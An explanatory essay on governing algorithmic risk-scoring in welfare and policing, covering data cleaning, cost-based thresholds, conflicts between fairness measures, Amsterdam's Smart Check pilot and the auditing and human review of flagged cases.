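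Reweighting keeps the records but makes some count for more. Amsterdam reweighted the training data for a welfare model to try to make it fairer. In the claims example above, each opened claim from someone with several jobs represents 10 claims, and each opened claim from anyone else represents 50. With those weights, the 40 and 32 irregular claims count as 400 and 1,600, which are the true numbers. However, one mistaken label in the second group now counts as 50 mistakes. Reweighting also can't help with a type of claim that nobody ever opened, because there are no records to weight.

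### Deleting a protected attribute

To avoid discrimination, the agency might delete protected attributes such as nationality, sex or ethnicity, but the remaining columns often contain proxies for them, which are inputs that carry much of the same information. Suppose 30% of foreign claimants have more than one job, compared with 10% of citizen claimants. A model that adds points for a second job will add them to foreign claimants three times as often, even if nationality is not one of its inputs. The investigators' old suspicion of people with several jobs then penalises foreigners, though nobody chose to do so. Several weak proxies together, such as postcode, household size and the year a tax record begins, can reveal more than any one of them.

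To check for proxies, the agency can train a second model to guess nationality from the remaining inputs. If it does much better than chance, those inputs still contain information about nationality. Testers need the deleted nationality data for this check and for any comparison of false positives between groups, so it makes sense to keep it in a separate file that they can use and the scoring model cannot.

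Removing every proxy would be a mistake, because income and household size can correlate with protected attributes and also determine what people are entitled to. The agency has to judge whether including each input is justified. Including a second job plausibly is, since more payslips mean more chances for an honest mistake. It's hard to think of a comparable reason for including a claimant's first language.

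### Documenting the choices

Apart from any legal duties on data quality, staff need to know what their predecessors did to the data. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, document the criteria for excluding any group from a compliance process and, where possible, include the exclusion mechanism in the technical specifications. It also called for records of the assumptions and data sources behind proposed compliance measures, and of every step in data-matching programmes.

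A useful entry at the benefits agency might read: "Dropped 1,900 claims with no payroll record; 40% were from people with several jobs; approved by the head of data." Writing only "removed incomplete records" would hide that a disproportionate share of the dropped claims came from people with several jobs. Without a detailed record, a claimant may be unable to contest a figure, and a reviewer may be unable to explain it. In Robodebt, the department sent notices without explaining how it had calculated the debt. The team can test its documentation by asking an outsider to rebuild the dataset from it and checking whether the result contains the same claims.

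### What cleaning cannot repair

Calculation can't recover facts that nobody recorded. Many patterns of fortnightly pay add up to A$26,000 a year, so nobody can work out the real pattern from the yearly total alone. Similarly, if payroll data records only when an employer filed wages, the agency's model can't distinguish a late filing from hidden income. Irregular claims that investigators never found will stay labelled as regular, however carefully staff clean the data.

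Measuring the accuracy of an automatic cleaning process is also very difficult without a set of records known to be fully correct, as *BoostClean* points out. The agency would have to create such a set, for instance by getting the payslips for 500 randomly chosen claims. If the missing fact turns out to matter, the agency can start collecting it, have a reviewer ask for it before any refusal, or stop using the model for that decision.

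## Deciding which errors matter more

Even with good data and a sensible objective, the benefits agency's model will make mistakes. Some honest claims look irregular and some irregular claims look ordinary, so their scores overlap. Moving the threshold to reduce false positives therefore increases false negatives, and vice versa. To reduce both, the agency needs a model that separates the claims better.

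### Two thresholds for one model

Suppose the agency removes several inputs it couldn't justify, such as a claimant's first language, and retrains the model. The new version is worse at telling irregular claims from honest ones than the old version, which found 1,500 irregular claims and wrongly flagged 3,500 honest ones. Managers are considering two thresholds. Threshold A catches 80% of irregular claims and flags 10% of honest ones. Threshold B, which is higher, catches 50% and flags 2%.

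| | Threshold A | Threshold B | No flags at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Irregular claims missed | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 9,800 | 1,960 | 0 |
| Precision | 14% | 34% | n/a |
| Claims classified correctly | 89.8% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Flagging nobody looks best in the last row. Overall accuracy counts false positives and false negatives as equally bad, though people rarely believe they are. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) treats accuracy as an unrealistic special case of net benefit, a measure that weighs correct flags against incorrect ones, but finds that accuracy is still the most common metric.

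Threshold A flags 8,440 claims that B lets through, of which 600 are irregular and 7,840 are honest. A is therefore the better choice only if missing an irregular claim is more than about 13 times as bad as wrongly flagging an honest one (7,840 divided by 600).

Whether it does depends on what happens to flagged claims. The agency's 2,000 irregular claims cost it €760 each on average, and the figures here assume the same average for the ones it misses. If a flag leads to a quick check that costs €20 of staff time, A costs €532,000 in checks and missed claims, and B costs about €819,000. If a flag leads to an automatic refusal, an honest claimant might lose €600 through late rent, borrowing and time spent on an appeal. A would then cost about €6.2 million and B about €1.9 million, while paying every claim unchecked would cost €1.5 million. The €600 is invented, but with automatic refusals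 B does more harm than good if honest claimants lose more than about €390 each.

### The threshold rule

If the model's scores are calibrated, the agency can calculate the best threshold directly. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so of the claims that score 30%, 30% are irregular. Let q be the probability that a particular claim is irregular, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP. Passing the claim has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − q) × C_FP ≤ q × C_FN, which rearranges to:

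**Flag when q ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. If a missed claim costs 13 times as much as a wrong flag, the threshold falls to 1/14, or about 7%. This matches the comparison of A and B, since about 7% of the claims that only A flags are irregular. The agency can therefore be right to flag a claim that is probably honest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can reasonably decline a large transaction that is most likely legitimate. The paper also derives a more general form of the rule that allows for the costs of correct decisions.

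A check costs €20 in staff time even when the flag is right, so it is worthwhile if the probability q times the money at stake is at least €20. For a claim with €200 at stake, q must be at least 10%, but for one with €3,000 at stake, 0.7% is enough. A single threshold for all claims doesn't account for this difference.

Elkan notes that costs need not be money, but they must be measured from the same baseline. A widely used set of German loan data came with costs of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. These costs are inconsistent because the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The benefits agency could make a similar mistake by recording €760 as a saving when it catches a claim and as a loss when it misses one. It would count the same money twice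 and set its threshold too low.

The probabilities can also be wrong. A score of 81 out of 100 shouldn't be read as an 81% chance of irregularity unless somebody has checked that the two match. Suppose half the files used to train the agency's model were irregular, but only 2% of real claims are. If the model gives a claim an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, those odds have to be multiplied by 2/98, which gives a corrected probability of about 7.5%. Elkan proved a version of this correction, which assumes that only the share of irregular claims differs between the training files and real claims. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines it with the cost rule, so that a hospital, for example, can adjust a threshold when a disease becomes more or less common.

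Limited staff can override all of this. If the agency can check only 3,000 claims, it should check the claims where a check would help most, and the number it can check in effect sets the threshold.

### Who should set the costs

Anyone who picks a threshold accepts some ratio between the harms of the two errors, whether or not they write it down. Managers who prefer A to B are acting as if a missed claim is at least 13 times as bad as a wrong flag. Reasonable people can disagree widely about such ratios. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) cites estimates that, for tools that predict reoffending, a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. She doesn't convert these into thresholds, but under the rule above they would mean flagging people at a 28% risk or at about 6%.

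Engineers can estimate how many honest claimants each threshold would flag, but they have no special knowledge of how bad it is to lose a month's rent. Managers know how missed claims affect the budget, but wrong flags mostly harm claimants. Someone publicly accountable for both kinds of error, such as a minister or the head of the agency, should probably decide after hearing from claimants. The ratio and the reasons for it belong in the same register as the objective.

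British police chiefs made such a decision in 2024. Forces search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, comparing a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns photographs whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on a smaller database. At a threshold of 0.9, it found the right person in 91.9% of searches where that person was in the database, and it made no false matches. At 0.8, it returned at least one wrong candidate in 0.04% of searches for White people who weren't in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%.

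Police chiefs had learned of the bias from an earlier review in September 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. (The percentages count any potential match, right or wrong, so they don't show how many real suspects the police lost.)

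There is a serious argument for the lower threshold, but it depends on officers recognizing false matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the setting police use, the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database, and that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every potential match. A false match does little harm if an officer quickly discards it. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and not evidence. A false match does far more harm to the people those investigators pursue.

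The way the police made the decision is harder to defend. The forces that wanted leads persuaded their own council to restore the old setting, and the people in the photographs had no say. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plans for a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

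### Why fairness measures conflict

The agency also has to decide how its errors should fall on different groups. It might want equal precision across groups, so that a flagged claim is equally likely to be irregular whichever group it comes from. It might also want honest people in every group to face the same risk of being flagged, and irregular claims in every group to have the same chance of being missed. If irregularity is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model generally can't achieve all three, even though each sounds like basic fairness.

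Chouldechova showed this with an identity that holds within any group:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group's claims that are irregular. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of irregular claims the system misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of honest claims it flags.

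The identity follows from counting flags. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of all the group's claims. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or about six at a precision of 14%. Multiplying these two numbers gives the wrong flags as a share of all claims, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives them as a share of honest claims.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 salaried claimants have irregular claims, and 4% of 10,000 self-employed claimants do, perhaps because their incomes are harder to report correctly. In both groups, the system has a precision of 14% and misses 20% of irregular claims.

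| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 200 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 320 |
| Wrong flags | about 980 | about 1,970 |
| Honest claims | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| False positive rate | about 10% | about 20% |

An honest self-employed person is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest salaried person, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. To cut the false positive rate for the self-employed to 10% at the same precision, the agency would have to miss about 61% of their irregular claims. Or it could let precision differ and give both groups a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. A flag would then be correct 25% of the time for the self-employed and 14% for the salaried. Chouldechova considers unequal precision the better choice in at least some cases. An organisation can sometimes equalise error rates by using a different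 threshold for each group, but then two people with the same score may be treated differently.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used them in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as higher risk and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending:

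| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that precision was similar for both groups, so a higher-risk rating meant much the same for each. Other researchers defended the tool, arguing that it was well calibrated by race.

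Both sides' figures were essentially right, and the identity explains how they could be. If Black defendants had had the same precision and false negative rate as White defendants, their higher base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of about 38%, compared with 23% for White defendants. Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which critics had said was too low.

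Which measure matters more depends on what happens to people who get high scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between the groups equals the extra sentence times the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added a year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White defendants who would not. When a high score leads to punishment or detention, Northpointe's answer does not seem strong enough to meet the complaint about this difference. When a high score brings extra support, false negatives may matter more, because they deprive people of help.

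Chouldechova calculates that, if precision for Black defendants were kept at the level for White defendants, equalising the false positive rates would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

Both sides' numbers have flaws. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the precision figures, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica relied on. A deeper problem is that the data use arrests as a proxy for crimes. According to official figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the measured difference in base rates is partly a difference in policing, much as the agency's old files made people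 with several jobs look riskier than they were.

### How far the conflict extends

Using a range of scores instead of a single cut-off doesn't remove the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for probabilities. In a group with base rate p, let x be the average score of honest claims and y the average score of irregular ones. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of irregular claims, so (1 − p)x + py = p. If x and y must also be the same in two groups with different base rates, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

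Other pairs of measures conflict too. Statistical parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that, when base rates differ, a system can satisfy at most one of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

These results rule out only exact equality, which most agencies don't need. Research reviewed in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that a system can come close to equality on several measures at once, and that this gets easier as models become more accurate. Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal precision and equal error rates can coexist when people adjust their conduct to the rule. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so for an imperfect system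 this requires the groups' base rates to become equal. That is more plausible for deliberate fraud than for honest mistakes, which make up most of the benefits agency's irregular claims.

### Amsterdam's choice

Amsterdam had to choose between such measures when it built a model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. A flag didn't lead to automatic refusal, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

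| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The city chose to equalise the last measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the second as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

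That is a defensible choice, and the city at least gave a reason for it. But the last measure understates the gap for applicants who have done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged when the city counted everyone in each group, and about 70% more likely when it counted only people whose applications didn't warrant investigation. The figures differ because a larger share of the non-Dutch applications in these data warranted investigation.

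Reweighting the training data largely closed the gap the city had targeted. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. Chouldechova's identity prevents the measures from all being equal across groups, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

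In the 2023 live pilot, the bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged too many people overall. Its threshold was 0.56, but more than half of its training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess flags, but not the new bias. The city shelved the project that November.

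## Testing, approving, monitoring and stopping the system

Amsterdam found the new bias in its reweighted welfare model because it tried the model on live applications before adopting it permanently. Tests on old applications had looked encouraging. To keep control of a design over time, an organisation needs several such checkpoints, and at each one somebody must have the power to say no. The benefits agency might arrange them like this:

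| Checkpoint | Question | Who answers it | Authority they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Should the agency use a model for this at all? | Head of the agency | To drop the project, even after paying a vendor |
| Test on held-out data | Does the model work on claims it hasn't seen? | Testers who don't report to the developers | To examine the model and data, and report directly to whoever approves it |
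| Test with reviewers | Do reviewers decide better with the score than without it? | The same testers | To take reviewers off their normal work |
| Pilot | Does the system work on live claims? | Pilot manager | To end the pilot early |
| Approval | Do the results justify wider use? | Minister or elected body | To refuse, or to attach conditions |
| Monitoring | Does it still work? | Audit team | To open any claim, flagged or not |
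| Change | What needs fixing? | A named model owner | To order changes and new tests |
| Suspension | Should it stop now? | A senior official on call | To stop it without the vendor's consent |

Held-out data are old claims that developers set aside before training, so that the model can't have memorised them. The agency could train on claims from January to September and test on those from October to December, since in real use the model will always score claims newer than the ones it learned from. But the held-out claims have the same kind of labels as the training claims, so if investigators unfairly suspected people with several jobs, a model that copies that bias will do well on the test.

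Testers also need to record which claims they held out from training. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data.

### Green's proposal for institutional oversight

Many governments allow algorithms on the condition that a person oversees each decision. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) found little evidence that people can do this reliably, and proposed making the institution justify the system before using it.

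In the first stage, the agency writes a report that answers two questions. One is whether to use an algorithm in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm can mostly take over a decision that needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The benefits agency could probably justify using a model to choose which claims to check, because that is close to a pure prediction problem, unlike judging whether a confused claimant deserves leniency.

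The report must also show that the proposed human oversight works. Green suggests testing the algorithm first on laypeople in a lab, which is quick and cheap, and then on the practitioners who will use it. The agency should plan how it will monitor its staff's use of the algorithm after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's permission. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule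 responds to them. This procedure is considerably weaker because the agency still makes the decision.

Green also wants to shift the blame for failures from frontline staff to the officials above them. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's proposal, the chief would have had to defend the choice of software before anyone used it.

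Such a process takes time and money. If 20 reviewers each judged 200 old claims at €20 a claim, the test would cost the benefits agency €80,000. Delay could cost more, because the agency's original model finds about 1,400 more irregular claims a year than the same number of random checks would, worth about €1.06 million. A six-month approval process would lose the agency about €530,000 of that. But if the agency skipped the process and launched automatic refusals, it would wrongly refuse 1,750 honest claimants in those six months. At €600 each, they would lose €1.05 million.

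One objection is that the existing human process never has to pass the same test. Green rightly replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean keeping things as they are, but an agency that rejects a model may well go back to its old process, as Amsterdam did. It would be fairer to put the old process through the same tests. Another problem is that voters may approve a system that mistreats an unpopular minority, and welfare claimants are often unpopular. Green accepts that getting robust public participation is an open challenge. Even so, the proposal seems right for decisions as serious as refusing a benefit. It would be excessive for a tool that sorts incoming post, but Green limits it to high-stakes uses.

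### Testing the model with its reviewers

The benefits agency's original model flags 3,500 honest claims a year. If reviewers clear nine in ten of these, 350 honest claimants lose their payment. If they clear only two in ten, 2,800 do. A test of the model on held-out data gives the same result in both cases, because it doesn't include the reviewers.

In ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, points out that regulators often require a human to make the final decision but ask for bias tests of the algorithm alone. Gillis and two co-authors showed with a formal model that the best design depends on whether the algorithm decides or only advises. If the human decision-maker is biased, removing a protected characteristic from the algorithm's inputs can widen the gap between groups in the final decisions. For example, a reviewer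 who wrongly believes that foreign claimants are more often dishonest may adjust a score that ignores nationality to fit that belief. A score that takes nationality into account could correct the belief.

The agency can test for this using old claims whose correct outcome it has established. It randomly shows each reviewer some claims with the score and some without, then compares the final decisions, overall and by group. If reviewers make no better decisions with the score, the agency has no reason to show it to them, even if the score is accurate.

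### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations into welfare applications were finding no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model that lets people inspect how it calculates scores, and gave it 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits.

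The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. It first saw the plan in autumn 2021, and its feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. In March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city carried on, since the committee could only advise.

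The elected city council heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was clearly being informed and not asked to vote. By Green's standards, Amsterdam did much of the first stage well but largely skipped the second.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before launching a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

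After the city reweighted the training data to close the gap by nationality, internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in mid-2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's own public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, describes what happened after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff and wrote instructions to reduce automation bias.

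The city judged the pilot on whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers. The model failed both tests. It flagged more people than before, and the applications it flagged were no more likely to merit investigation than the ones caseworkers had picked. The bias had also reversed and now fell on women and Dutch applicants.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city did not reject algorithms in general. In a letter that October, its administration had called giving them up entirely neither possible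 nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

Stopping was the right decision, mainly because using the model led to more investigations that were no better targeted. Bias is a weaker reason for stopping than it seems, since the city went back to caseworkers whose mistakes fell on the same groups. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed this several times. The public record is also poor. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it assesses applications better than staff do.

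### Why audits must include unflagged cases

Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the pilot's applications. In the Pulitzer Center story, a human was to review each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register entry is closer to the Lighthouse account. It says unflagged applications went to ordinary benefits staff, who could refer any that looked doubtful. If that is what happened, the city had no systematic way to find out what the model was missing.

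The benefits agency would have the same problem if it checked only flagged claims. Its original model catches 1,500 irregular claims and misses 500. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears that the model can't recognise, and it now misses 1,000. Precision stays at 30%, so a report on flagged claims would show no change, although the share of irregular claims that the model misses has risen from 25% to 40%. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims would find about 5 irregular ones before the change and 10 or 11 after it. Chance could produce a difference that small, so the agency would need to audit several thousand claims to be confident that the model was missing more.

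UWV, the Dutch unemployment insurance agency, uses a model to pick out new applicants who may have lost their jobs through their own fault. According to the Algorithm Register's *Risk scan of Negligent Unemployment*, UWV routinely adds randomly selected applications to the flagged ones, at a rate of 30%, and doesn't tell staff which are which. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a file is suspicious just because they received it. The random files also give UWV a control group.

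Audits also have to be large enough to reveal differences between groups. Suppose the true false positive rate is 10% for salaried claimants and 15% for self-employed ones. The number of honest claims the agency needs from each group is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the groups were really the same, the test would find a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance that the test will detect a real gap of this size. The agency therefore needs 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680, honest claims per group. It would expect about 68 wrong flags among the salaried claimants and 102 among the self-employed.

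Reviewers would not notice this from memory, because they mostly see flagged claims and don't know how many honest claims from each group passed without a flag. Since 98% of claims are honest, an audit of about 700 random claims per group would be enough, and would cost about €28,000 in total. Smaller gaps need much larger samples. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 3,800 honest claims per group. For a small group, such as migrant women in one postcode, there may never be enough claims, so de Zwart's worry is hard to address statistically.

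Amsterdam's pilot may have been too small. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 applications from men and 18.3% of 800 from women, which would produce the 22% gap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. This supports de Koning's request for more testing, but it also means the city could not have shown the model to be fair.

Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. That is slightly too strong, since Amsterdam found its first bias in a test that affected nobody, though that test did not predict the second bias.

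### Mapping who can correct whom

An audit is useful only if its results reach somebody who can act on them. System-safety analysis, which engineers have used in fields such as aviation, can be used to check whether they do. It treats safety as a property of the whole organisation, including its software, staff, managers and regulators.

In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) applied the method to UWV and to SVB, the agency that pays Dutch state pensions and child benefit. They began with the losses to prevent, such as unjust investigations and unclaimed benefits. Next they listed hazards that could lead to those losses, such as flawed logic or information in an algorithm. They then drew diagrams of who controls what, with instructions running down and feedback running up. Finally, they looked for places where control could fail and wrote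 scenarios of how those failures might harm people.

*Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (Segeren, 2024), the underlying master's thesis, gives four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, an adequate understanding of the process, and a way to observe its current state. At the benefits agency, a reviewer may know that the model keeps flagging people with late-filing employers but be unable to change it, while the head of data can change the model but may never see the reviewers' overrides. Each lacks one condition, so the fault persists even if both are good at their jobs.

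The Dutch diagrams show similar gaps. In one scenario, UWV consults its clients' representatives while developing a model. Once the model is in use, UWV stops consulting them and monitors a fixed set of indicators, which may never reveal a wrong assumption that the developers built in. A new national supervisor was supposed to coordinate oversight of algorithms, but at the time of the study it had no formal powers and had to rely on persuasion and on other regulators.

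Feedback can arrive too late, as it did with another UWV model, this one for finding people who stayed abroad while receiving benefits. According to government answers to parliamentary questions, published in Officiële bekendmakingen, nobody connected warnings in a 2020 data protection report to this model until May 2022, when UWV had already finished implementing it. UWV sought outside legal advice that September and later discontinued the model. A UWV manager told Segeren that the model had been through both a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment.

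The method has limits. The scenarios describe how harm could happen, and Segeren based them on documents, eight interviews and some assumptions. Segeren and colleagues found it hard to derive specific safety rules for such a broad system, partly because people disagree about what counts as safe. Deciding what to include in the diagrams is also somewhat subjective. Segeren did the research as an intern at the authority that houses the new supervisor, which could have influenced the conclusions about the supervisor's lack of power. Still, drawing the diagram takes few resources and can help an agency find missing connections before an accident.

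### Control that exists only on paper

An agency can have a test report, an ethics committee and a monitoring dashboard and still be unable to stop its model.

One sign is that nobody has written down when to stop. Without criteria, the people who built the system can always ask to try one more fix. The benefits agency could decide before launch to suspend the model if precision falls below 20%, or if an audit confirms that one group's false positive rate is 1.5 times another's. Some alarms will be false. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports results for eight demographic comparisons, and if an agency ran eight independent tests every month at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model would fail at least one in about a third of months. A first alarm should therefore trigger a larger audit, and the agency should suspend the model if that audit confirms the gap. But one proven case of the software causing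 an unlawful refusal is enough to stop it.

To stop using the model, the agency also needs another way to choose claims for checking. If it has dismissed the staff who used to do this, its managers will be reluctant to switch the model off, whatever the audit finds. A simple fallback, such as random checks, makes suspension realistic. The agency must also reopen the claims that the faulty model led it to refuse.

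Another sign is that the model has no owner. The benefits department says the model belongs to IT, and IT says it belongs to the vendor. UWV's written policy avoids this by making the division that uses a model its owner. A team in another division develops the model, and an outside firm checks the code. UWV then freezes the model, so it changes only when somebody decides to change it.

Control is weakest when only the vendor can change or inspect the model. The UWV manager told Segeren that outside validation works for UWV because it builds its own models. An organisation that outsources both building and validation, the manager said, has very little control left. Confidential contracts can also prevent outsiders from checking who controls a system. When Amnesty International studied Denmark's welfare fraud algorithms, the IT company NNIT cited confidentiality and gave no further information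 about its contracts with the authorities, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. That doesn't prove that the Danish authorities lacked control.

A deployer that buys its model should insist on access to records of every score, advance notice of updates, and the right to return to an earlier version or switch the model off. It can test these rights by suspending the model for a day and checking whether anyone has to call the vendor first.

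## Setting up review of individual decisions

The benefits agency needs reviewers because some of its model's flags will be wrong, however carefully it tests the model. Suppose the agency has chosen threshold A for its retrained model, which then flags 11,400 claims a year, 1,600 of them irregular and 9,800 honest. Managers have to decide which claims reviewers see, when they see them, and what they can do about them.

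### Before every decision, in selected cases, or on request

Under the strictest arrangement, no decision takes effect until a reviewer approves it. This suits decisions that are serious and hard to reverse, provided there aren't too many of them. Reviewing all 100,000 claims at 30 minutes and €20 each would take 50,000 hours and cost €2 million, more than the €1.52 million the agency loses to irregular claims. But paying an honest claim harms nobody, so the agency can require approval only for refusals. Reviewers then check the 11,400 flagged claims, which takes 5,700 hours.

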